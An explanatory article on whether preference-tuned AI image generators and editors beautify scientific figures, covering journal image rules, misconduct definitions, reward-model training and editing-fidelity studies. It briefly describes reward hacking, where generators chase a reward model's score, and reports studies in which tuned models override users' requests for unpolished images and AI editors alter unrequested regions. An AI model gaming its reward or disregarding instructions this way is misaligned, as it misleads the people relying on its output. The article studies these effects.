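# Preference-tuned image tools and the integrity of scientific figures

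## When does tidying a scientific figure become falsification?

Biology laboratories have long used software such as Adobe Photoshop to prepare figures for research papers. Researchers can now also use image models, which are AI systems that generate a picture from a written description or redraw all or part of an existing one (generative editing). Developers often train these models further so that their pictures score higher with human raters, or with a second model that predicts human ratings. This training, called preference tuning, rewards pictures that people like, but a scientific figure has to show what an instrument recorded, including the noise, stains and blur.

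The worry is beautification, which means altering a figure to make it look cleaner or more attractive in a way that can change what it shows, whatever the author intended. No study appears to have measured how often AI tools do this to published figures, but beautification is older than AI, and earlier rules, cases and surveys give a baseline. *Drawing a line* (Frow, 2012), a study of how journals came to regulate image processing, reports statistics from the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded biomedical research. Questioned images featured in 2.5% of its cases in 1989–90 and in 68% of the cases it opened in 2007–08. These were allegations, and some of the growth probably reflects easier detection, because editors could enlarge figures and change their contrast on screen once authors began submitting digital files.

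### Three kinds of figure

How much an edit matters depends on what the picture is for. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* sets different limits on AI for three kinds of figure. Explanatory images, such as flow charts, timelines and schematic drawings, illustrate a concept or process. Data visualisations, such as plots, charts and heatmaps, are calculated from a dataset. Primary research images, such as micrographs, western blots, radiology scans and photographs of patients, are the observations themselves.

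Suppose someone removes a small grey mark from a schematic drawing of a cell, a scatter plot and a micrograph. In the drawing, the mark probably stood for nothing, and the drawing explains the idea just as well without it. In the scatter plot, the mark may be a data point, so deleting it may change the result shown, but anyone with the dataset can redraw the plot and see that a point is missing. In the micrograph, the mark may be dust on the lens or a cluster of protein. Because the pixels are the measurement, there is no separate table of numbers that could show which it was.

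Mike Rossner introduced systematic image checks at the *Journal of Cell Biology* in 2002, when he was its managing editor. In Rossner (2021), *Comments on STM "Recommendations for handling image integrity issues"*, he responded to guidance from the publishers' trade association STM and objected to the phrase "images and data" because images are data. *Image manipulation* (2016), an article on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, contrasts fashion photography, where retouching is normal, with news photography, where it is unacceptable, and groups laboratory scientists with photojournalists.

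### Reading a blot and a micrograph

A western blot detects a chosen protein in a mixture of thousands. The reviews *Residual host cell proteins* and *Methodology and Applications of Disease Biomarker Identification in Human Serum* describe the standard steps. A researcher loads samples side by side at one end of a gel and applies an electric current, which sorts the proteins by size because smaller ones travel through the gel faster. The researcher then transfers the proteins to a membrane, blocks the bare parts of the membrane so that antibodies don't stick there, and adds an antibody that binds the chosen protein. A label attached to this antibody, or to a second one that binds it, produces a signal that film or a camera records.

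The result is a set of vertical lanes, one per sample, crossed by dark bands. A band's position indicates the protein's size, and its darkness roughly indicates the amount. Most blots also have some grey background. The method can detect picograms of protein (trillionths of a gram), so a band only slightly darker than its surroundings may well be real. It might be a small quantity of the protein, a fragment of it or a chemically modified form. It might also be a different protein that the antibody also binds, which a careful reader would want to know.

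To make a fluorescence micrograph, a researcher attaches a glowing label to a protein inside a cell, lights the cell with one colour and records the different colour that the label gives off. Bright areas show where the protein has gathered. The dim haze between them may be stray light, or it may be the same protein spread thinly through the cell. In *CSI: cell biology*, a report for *Nature*, Helen Pearson (2005) gave the example that innocent tidying can erase low levels of labelled protein in the cytoplasm, the material around the cell's nucleus.

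A figure's overall look also influences readers. Frow reports that journal editors believed a high-quality image should reflect skill and effort at the laboratory bench, and worried that software had broken this link. A spotless background may therefore suggest a careful experiment even when nobody draws a conclusion from the background itself.

### The rules before generative AI

Few journals had explicit policies when digital editing first became easy. The most influential policy was the *Journal of Cell Biology*'s, which Rossner and the cell biologist Ken Yamada published there in 2004. Several other journals used it as a starting point for their own. Its central rule, which Frow reprints, is that no specific feature of an image may be "enhanced, obscured, moved, removed, or introduced."

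The text also allows authors to change brightness, contrast or colour balance if they apply the change to the whole image and it hides nothing present in the original. These adjustments are linear, meaning the software multiplies every pixel's value by the same number and adds the same constant. Authors must disclose nonlinear adjustments in the figure legend. Changing gamma, for example, is nonlinear because it raises each pixel's value to a power, which brightens or darkens the mid-tones more than the extremes. Authors who combine pieces of different gels, or of different parts of one gel, must mark the joins, usually with a dividing line, and explain them in the legend.

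Frow compared this text with the guidelines of *Science* and the *Nature* journals and found much the same requirements, along with a duty to keep the original data. The *Journal of Cell Biology* could withdraw its acceptance of a paper if the authors failed to produce the originals, whether or not anyone had manipulated the figure. Read literally, the rules forbid even harmless cleaning. Frow notes that this includes removing a speck of dust, or a routine blemish that everyone in the laboratory knows to come from the equipment.

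That may seem excessive, but the case for it is that readers can't dispute an author's judgment that a speck is meaningless if the author has removed it.

### A faint band disappears

Suppose researchers want to know whether a drug changes the amount of a protein in cells. They run a blot with one lane for untreated cells and one for treated cells. Both lanes show strong, equally dark bands at the expected size, but the treated lane also has a faint band lower down. The researchers attribute the faint band to the antibody and would like a cleaner figure.

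Measure brightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and let the strong bands stand at 20, the faint band at 75 and the background at 80. A contrast adjustment might subtract 15 from every pixel, multiply the result by a fixed number and cut off anything above 100:

| | Original | Multiplied by 1.54 | Multiplied by 1.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bands | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Faint band | 75 | 92 | 100 |
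| Background | 80 | 100 | 100 |

The smaller multiplier turns the background white and makes the faint band slightly easier to see, at 8 steps from the background instead of 5. The larger multiplier makes the band as white as the background, and no later adjustment of that file can restore it. Both adjustments treat every pixel alike, but only the smaller one follows the rules, because the larger one eliminates information. The authors could also use Photoshop's clone stamp to copy a patch of clean background over the band, or ask a generative editor to clean up the background. If either edit erases the band, they have removed a specific feature.

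The paper's conclusion, that the drug leaves the amount of protein unchanged, may well hold. But a band lower in the lane means a smaller protein, so the drug might be causing the cells to cut some of the protein into fragments. Or the antibody might be binding a second, unrelated protein, which would be a reason to trust the strong band less. Someone who checks the cleaned figure for either possibility will wrongly conclude that there was no sign of it, and can't tell that the original showed one.

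### What the 2016 survey counted

The best-known estimate of how many papers contain problematic images comes from Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*. They examined 20,621 papers containing the term "Western blot", published in 40 journals from 1995 to 2014. About two-fifths of the papers came from one journal, *PLoS One*. Elisabeth Bik inspected the figures by eye, using only the colour adjustment in an ordinary image viewer when something seemed wrong. Her two co-authors then independently reviewed each suspect figure, and a paper counted only if all three agreed, which they did for 90.4% of the papers she had picked out. The study included blots, micrographs, photographs and plots from flow cytometry (a method that measures cells one at a time), but not bar charts or line graphs.

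They found inappropriate duplication in 782 papers, or 3.8%:

| What the figure contained | Papers | Share of the 782 |
|---|---|---|
| The same panel presented as different experiments | 230 | 29.4% |
| Overlapping images, shifted, rotated or reversed | 356 | 45.5% |
| Duplication with alteration, such as copied bands or cells | 196 | 25.1% |

The rate ranged from 0.3% in the *Journal of Cell Biology*, which screened its figures before publication, to 12.4% in the *International Journal of Oncology*. Later surveys have mostly found higher rates. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (2025) lists rates of 6.1%, 16%, 19% and over 25% from other samples, and finds 40% in animal research on a type of brain haemorrhage. The spread suggests that the rate depends heavily on which papers a survey examines.

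None of this measures beautification. Bik and colleagues deliberately did not classify two kinds of alteration as problematic. The first was the undisclosed cut, where an abrupt change in background between lanes suggests that they were not neighbours on the original gel. The second, which they called beautification in a narrower sense than the one used here, was signs of patching in background where no band of interest is expected, perhaps to cover a smudge or stain. They recognised that neither was best practice, but reasoned that neither necessarily made the data inaccurate.

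This was a sensible choice for a survey of duplication, since nobody can tell what lies under a patch without the original. But it means the blot in the example above would probably have passed, because the authors expected no band of interest where the faint one lay. The 3.8% is therefore neither an estimate of beautification nor an upper limit on it. Visual screening also depends on traces such as repeated patterns and visible seams, and Bik and colleagues could not determine how many problems they had missed.

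### Effect and intent

The US federal regulation *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (HHS, 2024; 42 CFR Part 93) defines falsification for biomedical and behavioural research with Public Health Service support. Its current requirements have applied since January 2026. Falsification includes tampering with materials, equipment or processes, and changing or omitting data "such that the research is not accurately represented in the research record." That record includes journal articles as well as raw data. The missing faint band could qualify under this wording, because the definition concerns the accuracy of the record and does not mention motive.

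A finding of misconduct also requires a significant departure from the accepted practices of the research community, and the person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The evidence must show that all this is more likely than not. Honest error does not count. These rules are from the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, as it stood in August 2026. An author can therefore publish a figure that misleads readers without committing misconduct.

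Rossner proposed that editors ask, in order, whether there is reason to suspect manipulation, whether the authors have the source data, whether the figure represents those data accurately and, if not, whether the difference affects their interpretation. He argued that intent has no bearing on whether to publish, correct or retract, though it matters to an institution that has to judge a person. The STM guidance instead ranks cases by severity. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the lowest tier includes images that authors have "beautified" without changing the conclusion. The guidance also let editors leave such minor issues aside. Rossner disagreed, arguing that doubt about any piece of published data matters to readers, even where the main conclusions stand. The faint band supports his view, since losing it might leave the paper's conclusion intact but still mislead a reader with a different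 question.

Editors who have compared figures with their originals mostly describe tidying rather than fraud. Rossner told Pearson that roughly 20% of the manuscripts his journal accepted had at least one figure that needed to be remade, in the vast majority of cases because of innocent changes. Frow reports a later estimate from the same journal that 25% of manuscripts contained inappropriate manipulation, and that in 1% it affected the interpretation of the data. A *Nature Cell Biology* editorial, *Accurately reporting research* (2009), likewise attributed most manipulation to attempts to "beautify". These are editors' impressions, largely from one field, and authors whose figures are questioned have a motive to call their changes innocent. Still, the gap between 25% and 1% suggests that cosmetic editing was routine well before image models existed.

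A journal can retract a paper over altered figures even when the intent seems innocent and the conclusions hold. Pearson describes a postdoctoral researcher who cut and pasted bands in western blots for a 2003 paper in *Nature Cell Biology*. He said that one change was a mistake and that he had made the others for clarity: "I thought that it was acceptable." In 2004 he and the head of his laboratory published corrected figures that supported the original conclusions. Frow recounts that in 2007 the journal retracted that paper and a second one because of the number and severity of the manipulations, although it accepted that they had not affected the interpretation.

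A panel at Cardiff University similarly judged that undisclosed splicing or pasting in three figures of a 2008 paper on a mouse protein was unacceptable but not fabrication. The journal retracted the paper. Its notice, Donev, Sivasankar and colleagues (2014), *Retraction notice to "The mouse complement regulator CD59b…"*, explains that the panel had no reason to doubt the underlying science.

In both cases somebody chose which pixels to move. An author who asks a generative editor for a cleaner background makes no such choice, and may not notice that the tool has removed a band. HHS defines recklessness as "indifference to a known risk" of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Whether such an author was reckless would depend a good deal on what researchers can be expected to know about how these tools alter images.

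## How does training on human preferences change what an image tool produces?

Most image generators are diffusion models or close relatives. A developer first trains such a model on a very large collection of captioned images, so that it learns to turn random noise into a picture through many small steps. At this stage the model imitates the collection, so it can produce grainy, dim and badly framed photographs if the collection includes them. Preference tuning then makes the model produce more of the kinds of picture that people like.

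Preference tuning is widespread. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reviews the documentation of 18 downloadable models on LMArena, a website that ranks image generators by users' votes. As of August 2026, ten had undergone preference tuning, three had not, and the documentation was unclear for the other five.

### Turning choices into a score

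Preference tuning starts with people comparing two or more images that models generated from the same prompt (the written description) and picking the best one or ranking them. The instructions vary. As Mannering and colleagues describe, people were told to click the image they personally preferred for one public dataset, Pick-a-Pic, while the instructions for another, ImageRewardDB, stressed how well the image matched the text, its fidelity and its harmlessness.

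Nobody can rate every image that a model generates during training, so the developer uses these choices to train a reward model. This second model takes an image and its prompt and returns a number, r. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50%. If A scores two points more than B, it is 88%. Only the difference counts, so scores of 5 and 7 mean the same as scores of 0 and 2. The training then minimises this loss over all the recorded choices:

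Loss = −Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Suppose one picture in a pair scores two points more than the other. The pair adds 0.13 to the loss if raters chose the higher-scoring picture and 2.13 if they chose the other, in which case training shifts the scores to reduce the error. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that minimising the loss means matching the win rates in the data. The score therefore reflects how often a particular group of people would choose a picture. Accuracy affects it only where those people could see an error and cared about it.

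Some developers ask for absolute ratings instead. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) had annotators score images from 1 to 5 and trained the reward model to reproduce those scores. This gave better-looking results than paired choices. They rewarded a match with the prompt, aesthetic quality and, in portraits, facial attractiveness. Their annotators also marked images down for "unnatural smoothing" and repeated texture, so a reward need not favour artificially smooth images. But a picture generated from text has no original to compare it with, so "fidelity" in these instructions can only mean that the picture looks plausible and has no visible faults.

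### Raising the score without straying too far

The developer then uses the score to adjust the generator. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method in which the generator makes a group of images for each prompt and the reward model scores them. Training makes images like the above-average ones more likely and images like the below-average ones less likely.

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a generator that pursues nothing but its score can end up producing bad pictures that happen to score well. Researchers call this reward hacking. The standard precaution is to charge the generator for moving away from its starting point:

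Maximise: average r(x) − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here p is the tuned model's probability of producing each image x for a given prompt, and p_ref is the starting model's. The KL divergence is the average of log(p / p_ref) over the images the tuned model makes. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the tuned model concentrates on images that the starting model rarely made. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence. According to *Flow-DPPO* (2026), the penalty discourages reward hacking and helps the model retain abilities from its earlier training.

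The problem has an exact solution:

p_tuned(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the formula for p_tuned into the objective gives β · log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p_tuned). The first term doesn't depend on p, and a KL divergence can't be negative, so the objective is largest when p equals p_tuned.

Tuning multiplies each image's original probability by a factor that rises exponentially with its score. A small β makes this factor rise more steeply, so the model concentrates on high-scoring images and its output varies less, while a large β keeps the tuned model close to the original. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and trains the generator directly on the recorded choices, but its derivation starts from the same solution.

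### A grainy picture and a smooth one

Take a made-up case in which a prompt asks for a micrograph and the model can produce only two pictures. One is a grainy, faithful rendering that scores 5, and the other is a smooth one that scores 7. If both start out equally likely, tuning makes the smooth picture exp(2/β) times as likely as the grainy one. Now suppose instead that the user asks for visible grain, and that the starting model responds by making the grainy picture ten times as likely as the smooth one. The table shows how often the tuned model would produce the smooth picture in each case:

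| | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally likely at first | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| Grainy picture ten times likelier at first | 21% | 42% | 85% |

In the first row, where β = 1, the tuned model makes the smooth picture 88% of the time, which matches the share of raters the Bradley–Terry formula predicts would prefer it. At β = 0.5, the model exaggerates the raters' preference, making the grainy picture only one time in fifty although about one rater in eight would have chosen it.

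The second row is more worrying for somebody preparing a figure, because a modest difference in score can outweigh an explicit request. This assumes, though, that the reward model still gives the grainy picture 5 and the smooth one 7 after the user has asked for grain. A reward model that weighted the request properly would reverse the scores, and tuning would then make the grainy picture even more common.

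Real training only approximates this solution, but Liu and colleagues' experiments show the penalty's effect. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a downloadable generator, to raise its PickScore, the output of a reward model built from Pick-a-Pic. The average rose from 21.72 to 23.41 without the penalty and to 23.31 with it. Without the penalty, the pictures converged on a single style, and different random starting points gave nearly identical results. The penalty preserved variety and reduced the final score only slightly, so it left most of the pull towards the preferred look in place.

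### Asking for an unpolished picture

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user's request conflicts with general taste. Their paper, *Position*, is a position paper about artistic freedom rather than science, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They took 300 everyday image captions and had a language model rewrite each one to ask for two to four traits that raters usually dislike, such as poor lighting or low clarity. Ten image models then made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten prompt.

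Three of the comparisons were between a model tuned for aesthetics and a related model with less or no such tuning. Guo and colleagues scored the unpolished pictures with HPSv3, a recent reward model whose scores run from roughly 0 to 15. A lower score here means the model did more of what the user asked. They also had a language model judge whether the picture from the rewritten prompt fitted that prompt better than the ordinary picture did. Its verdicts agreed well with human judges' (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). They then used McNemar's test, which compares successes and failures on the same prompts, to check whether the tuned model succeeded less often.

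| Base model and tuned version | HPSv3, base | HPSv3, tuned | Lower success rate after tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev and DanceFlux | 9.07 | 12.78 | Yes, p < 10⁻¹⁰ |
| SDXL and Playground | 4.44 | 7.13 | Yes, p < 10⁻⁵ |
| SD3.5M and SD3.5M-PickScore | 6.54 | 10.68 | No clear difference, p = 0.57 |

All three tuned models made pictures that were more polished than the user had requested. In a second test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the probability of each difference in HPSv3 arising by chance was below one in ten billion. DanceFlux's developers had tuned it with an earlier model from the same series as HPSv3, which might bias its HPSv3 scores. But a separate judging model, which rated traits such as lighting and detail one by one, also rated the pictures from all three tuned models as significantly more polished.

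The evidence that tuned models fail to follow the prompt is less consistent. In about 64% of cases, the DanceFlux picture that was meant to be unpolished fitted the rewritten prompt no better than its ordinary one did. SD3.5M-PickScore showed no detectable fall in success. However, any advantage counts as success, however small, so a model can succeed and still tidy the picture more than the user wanted. Playground's score fell by 4.17 points in response to the request, about as much as SDXL's (4.04), but Playground started from a more polished default.

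The same pattern appeared with facial expressions. When prompts asked for an angry face, Flux Dev's images averaged 0.51 for anger, as scored by a model that matches images with text, while DanceFlux's averaged only 0.27. For happy faces, DanceFlux scored higher than Flux Dev.

### How reward models score deliberate flaws

Guo and colleagues also tested the reward models directly. They showed each one the rewritten prompt and both pictures, and checked whether it gave the higher score to the picture that fitted the prompt better. A coin toss would be right half the time:

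| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BLIP-L (no preference training) | 0.965 |
| CLIP-L (no preference training) | 0.913 |
| PickScore | 0.851 |
| HPS | 0.835 |
| ImageReward | 0.762 |
| MPS | 0.706 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.565 |
| HPSv3 | 0.381 |

BLIP-L and CLIP-L only measure how well an image matches a text, and their results show that even small models could interpret the unusual prompts. Developers built several of the reward models on networks from these two families, so the lower scores probably come from the preference training. But HPSv3 is an extreme case. Most of the other reward models chose correctly far more often, and a generator tuned on PickScore would receive the right signal for most such pairs.

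Guo and colleagues also tested 2,928 real photographs collected from photography websites. The photographs appeared to break convention deliberately, with features such as motion blur, image grain, and unusual colour or composition. For each one, the researchers generated a clean picture of the same content and scored both against a caption that asked for the unconventional style. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.90 points higher on average across all categories, including composition and emotion. The gap was about 8 points for intentional blur and for extreme exposure, and 13.2 points for what the researchers call analog degradation.

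These traits carry information in a micrograph. Much of the grain in a dim fluorescence image comes from the small number of photons that reached the detector, so readers can use it to judge how far to trust a faint structure. Blur shows how finely the microscope could resolve detail and whether the structure was in focus. A patch of pure white may mean the detector reached its limit and brightness there no longer tracks the amount of protein. A tool that favours clean pictures could remove all of these signs and make the figure look as if it came from a better experiment.

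But Guo and colleagues tested no micrographs, blots or other scientific images. HPSv3 may score a micrograph quite differently from an art photograph, particularly if the prompt names the imaging technique. Their results are a good reason to test scientific images, but they can't be used to predict the outcome.

### Different targets give different pictures

Two other models in the same study followed the unpolished prompts well. One of them, Google's Nano Banana, changed its output the most. Its HPSv3 score fell by 9.35 points between the ordinary and unpolished versions, compared with 5.18 for the next largest fall, and its pictures kept the requested subject. Nano Banana is a closed model, so outsiders can't tell how much preference tuning Google applied or what that tuning rewarded. Still, its results show that a popular commercial tool can produce ugly pictures on request.

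Flux Krea's developers did use preference tuning, but they tuned the model to their own team's taste, partly to avoid the typical look of AI images. BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, Black Forest Labs' announcement of the model, describes that look as oversaturated. Flux Krea followed the unpolished prompts better than any other member of the Flux family, with an average HPSv3 score of 7.71 against 9.07 for Flux Dev. Guo and colleagues suggest that its specific taste may have preserved some flexibility. They also note that it started from a rawer version of Flux and received fairly light tuning, so the choice of target may explain only part of the difference.

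Liu and colleagues used the same method to tune two copies of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one on PickScore and the other on GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. GenEval tuning raised accuracy on that test from 63% to 95%. When Guo and colleagues asked both versions for unpolished pictures, the PickScore version averaged 10.68 on HPSv3 and the GenEval version averaged 6.55, almost the same as the untuned model. So tuning a model doesn't always make its pictures prettier, and it can improve accuracy where software can check the answer.

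Changing the reward can also replace one distortion with another. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) examined virtual try-on, in which an image model shows a particular garment on a person. This task is closer to scientific imaging than most, because the picture should match a real object. A reward based on a pass-or-fail checklist led models to blur the fabric, probably because a smooth surface avoids errors in fine patterns. A single score for overall quality instead led to stronger colours and contrast, which could misrepresent the garment. These observations come from looking at the outputs, so they don't establish how often either distortion occurs.

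In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) saw a similar drift towards vivid, oversaturated pictures when they tuned a model on HPS. They also tested eight existing reward models on 202 pairs of images, each with one sound picture and one with visible faults. HPS scored the sound picture higher in 53% of the pairs. ImageReward, the best of the eight, did so in 66%.

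Hong and colleagues then added a reward for avoiding such faults, which they developed from about 200 example images. On a benchmark that rates realism from 0 to 1, the model tuned on HPS alone scored 0.45, and the one tuned on both rewards scored 0.58. Adding the second reward also lowered the aesthetic rating from 0.61 to 0.55. The untuned model scored 0.36 for realism, so tuning on HPS alone had still raised the overall realism score.

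Realism and adherence to the prompt are still not enough for a research figure. When a model adds convincing grain on request, the grain is generated and bears no relation to the noise that a detector recorded. Nano Banana and Flux Krea show that tools can avoid a bias towards polish, but the experiment didn't require them to preserve a measurement.

### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues found that asking raters to judge quality instead of beauty removes only part of the bias. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, telling them the faces were AI-generated although half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by fidelity or quality, and others by aesthetic preference. Afterwards, everyone rated how attractive each face was.

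The key comparison involved only the real photographs, since these should differ little in technical quality. Participants tended to rank the more attractive face higher under both instructions (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetics). The effect was smaller when the instruction mentioned fidelity (p = 0.028). However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the rankings may have influenced the ratings.

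The researchers next looked for the same bias in reward models. They took 100 face images and used software to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes one at a time, which gave 16,000 edited pictures. For four of the five preference-trained models, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For ImageReward, the correlation was only 0.30, and three other attributes had stronger ones. The instructions used to collect its training data put the least weight on personal taste, which may explain the difference. The editing software may have changed other features along with attractiveness, but HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness, at 0.35, in two sets of unedited photographs.

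This bias can override a prompt. Mannering and colleagues asked several generators for "a photo of an unattractive face" and used HPSv2.1 to guide the result by adjusting the random noise from which the picture starts, leaving the generator unchanged. With a generator called PixArt-α, the average attractiveness of the faces, as estimated by another model on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The HPSv2.1 score also rose, even though the pictures now contradicted the request. Two experiments that retrained generators on human preferences also produced more attractive faces, and the faces became younger and more feminine. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that optimising images with HPS or ImageReward turned diverse subjects into white ones.

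These effects may not be the same size for images of blots and cells. But raters may well have the same difficulty separating how good a picture is from how much they like its contents. They could favor a smooth cell with crisp edges the way they favor an attractive face, and a rater who never saw the specimen would have little basis for objecting.

Mannering and colleagues removed much of the bias from the scores. For faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a simple correction cut the correlation between HPSv3's scores and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction relies on a separate model that estimates attractiveness. To correct for beautification in scientific images, a developer would need to measure how far a picture departs from the recording, which requires access to the recording.

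Editing tools start from an existing image, and the reward model that Xu and colleagues built for editing receives that image, the instruction and the result. They found that a general check for visual consistency missed subtle changes to people's faces, so they added a dedicated scorer for facial identity. Reinforcement learning (training on a reward) can also make an editor lose content that nobody asked it to change, and there is no dedicated scorer for faint bands on a blot.

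## Do AI editors change parts of an image they were not asked to change?

AI editors often do, because most of them redraw the whole picture even when the request concerns one small part. In conventional software, a researcher who paints over a smudge changes only the pixels under the brush. A curves adjustment changes the whole image, but it replaces each brightness value according to a fixed rule, so two equally dark pixels stay equally dark. Anyone with the original file and the settings can reproduce the edit.

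An AI editor that takes written instructions has no such rule. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Where to Edit*, describe the design of two downloadable editing models, Qwen-Image-Edit and Step1X-Edit. An edit takes four steps:

1. An encoder compresses the original image into a grid of tokens, which are lists of numbers that each summarise a small patch.
2. The model sets up a second grid for the new image and fills it with random noise.
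3. The model removes the noise in a few dozen rounds, using the instruction and the original's tokens as a guide.
4. A decoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

The model has to reconstruct even the regions it was not asked to change, because it doesn't copy any pixels from the original. Nothing in the design fixes which tokens should stay the same. The encoder also discards some fine detail, so even a perfect copy of the tokens would produce slightly different pixels.

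In one example from He and colleagues, Qwen-Image-Edit added a requested object to a portrait but also altered the person's appearance, which they call "human beautification". In another, it removed something from a scene but also moved an elephant.

AI editors can change an image even when asked to leave it unaltered. *Do Underwater Image Quality Metrics Agree with Human Perception?* (2026) tested the prompt "Produce an exact replica of the provided image, with no alterations" on underwater photographs, using each output as the next input. Repeated edits added noise and shifted the colours. In one sequence, Google's Nano Banana 2 redrew the scene from the tenth step onwards. The prompt came from *Banana100* (2026), which put AI-generated pictures through 100 successive edits. A single edit would do much less damage, but researchers often revise a figure several times, and errors can build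 up if each revision starts from the last output.

### Measuring the change

A single score for the whole image can't separate unrequested changes from the edit itself. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Balancing Preservation and Modification* that common measures could rank a noisy copy of the original, or a new picture generated from the instruction alone, above a properly edited image. Researchers can avoid this by drawing a mask around the part the instruction concerns and measuring the rest separately.

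A standard measure is PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio. It starts from the mean squared error over the N pixels outside the mask:

MSE = (1/N) · Σ (original − edited)²

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the highest possible brightness. PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher number means a closer match. The square root of the MSE gives a typical error, which equals 10^(−PSNR/20) as a share of the brightness range. A PSNR of 40 dB means a typical error of 1%, and 20 dB means 10%. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so a typical error of 6% could mean that every pixel is off by 6%, or that one pixel in a hundred is off by 60% and the rest match exactly.

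### Better edits, worse surroundings

In *CoCoEdit*, presented at ICML, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) added masks to two public tests of editing models, GEdit-Bench and ImgEdit-Bench. Software drew the masks and widened them slightly, and the researchers corrected the faulty ones. They left out requests that affect the whole picture, such as a change of style. An AI model that can interpret images then scored the quality of each edit.

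They tested two editing models with and without Edit-R1, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards edits rated highly by an AI judge. They also tested their own method, CoCoEdit, which adds a reward for leaving the rest of the image alone. These are the results on GEdit-Bench, with typical errors calculated from the average PSNR:

| Model | Editing score (0–10) | PSNR outside the edit | Typical error |
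|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 6.286 | 24.168 dB | 6.2% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext with Edit-R1 | 7.113 | 19.013 dB | 11.2% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext with CoCoEdit | 6.939 | 25.331 dB | 5.4% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 7.560 | 19.488 dB | 10.6% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit with Edit-R1 | 7.746 | 18.441 dB | 12.0% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit with CoCoEdit | 7.754 | 22.283 dB | 7.7% |

Edit-R1 made FLUX.1 Kontext better at the requested edits but nearly doubled the error outside the mask. CoCoEdit achieved most of the same improvement in editing while slightly reducing that error, so the increase was avoidable. Part of the increase may have occurred because the untuned model edited too little, since a model that ignores the instruction and returns the original gets a perfect PSNR. Edit-R1 had a much smaller effect on Qwen-Image-Edit, which already changed a good deal outside the mask. It also lowered the PSNR of both models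 on ImgEdit-Bench.

CoCoEdit's reward combines the judge's rating with a similarity score for the area outside the mask:

Reward = 0.8 · judge's rating + 0.2 · similarity

The similarity score averages PSNR, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. When Wu and colleagues weighted the rating and the similarity equally, Qwen-Image-Edit learned to avoid editing at all. They therefore kept the 0.8 to 0.2 split and added two penalties. One penalizes highly rated edits for changes outside the mask, and the other penalizes poorly rated edits for changing too little inside it. The finished model doesn't need a mask. When they trained on the same images with the judge's rating alone, Qwen-Image-Edit's PSNR fell to 18.236 dB, so the improvement came from the new reward and penalties rather than better training data.

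Thirty volunteers, most of them computer vision researchers, also ranked the results for 100 images. They saw the original and the mask, and considered both how well the edit succeeded and whether it made unnecessary changes. FLUX.1 Kontext's average rank worsened from 2.1 to 2.6 after Edit-R1 training (1 is best), and Qwen-Image-Edit's worsened from 2.7 to 3.3. Both models ranked best with CoCoEdit. People can evidently object to this kind of damage when they can compare the result with the original.

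### What such errors could do to a blot

Take the made-up western blot from earlier, with strong bands at a brightness of 20, a faint band at 75 and a background of 80. Researchers estimate the amount of protein from the difference between band and background, which is 60 steps for the strong bands and 5 for the faint one. Suppose an editing model lightens one band by its typical error and leaves the background alone:

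| Typical error | Loss of signal in a strong band | Effect on the faint band |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 steps (CoCoEdit) | 9% | Disappears |
| 6.2 steps (FLUX.1 Kontext) | 10% | Disappears |
| 11.2 steps (Edit-R1) | 19% | Disappears |

If this happened only in the lane from the drug-treated cells, the drug would seem to have reduced the protein by up to a fifth.

The damage depends on how the errors are distributed, which PSNR doesn't measure. If they varied randomly from pixel to pixel, averaging over a band of 400 pixels would shrink an error of 11.2 steps to about 0.6. If the whole image became uniformly lighter, the difference between band and background would not change. Errors are harmful when they affect one lane more than its neighbours, and nobody seems to have tested how often that happens.

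The test images were mostly everyday photographs, which is another reason not to apply these numbers directly to research figures. The judge also rated how well an edit had worked and its visual quality, not its beauty. The experiment therefore shows that training for a judge's approval can reduce fidelity, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a preference for attractive pictures.

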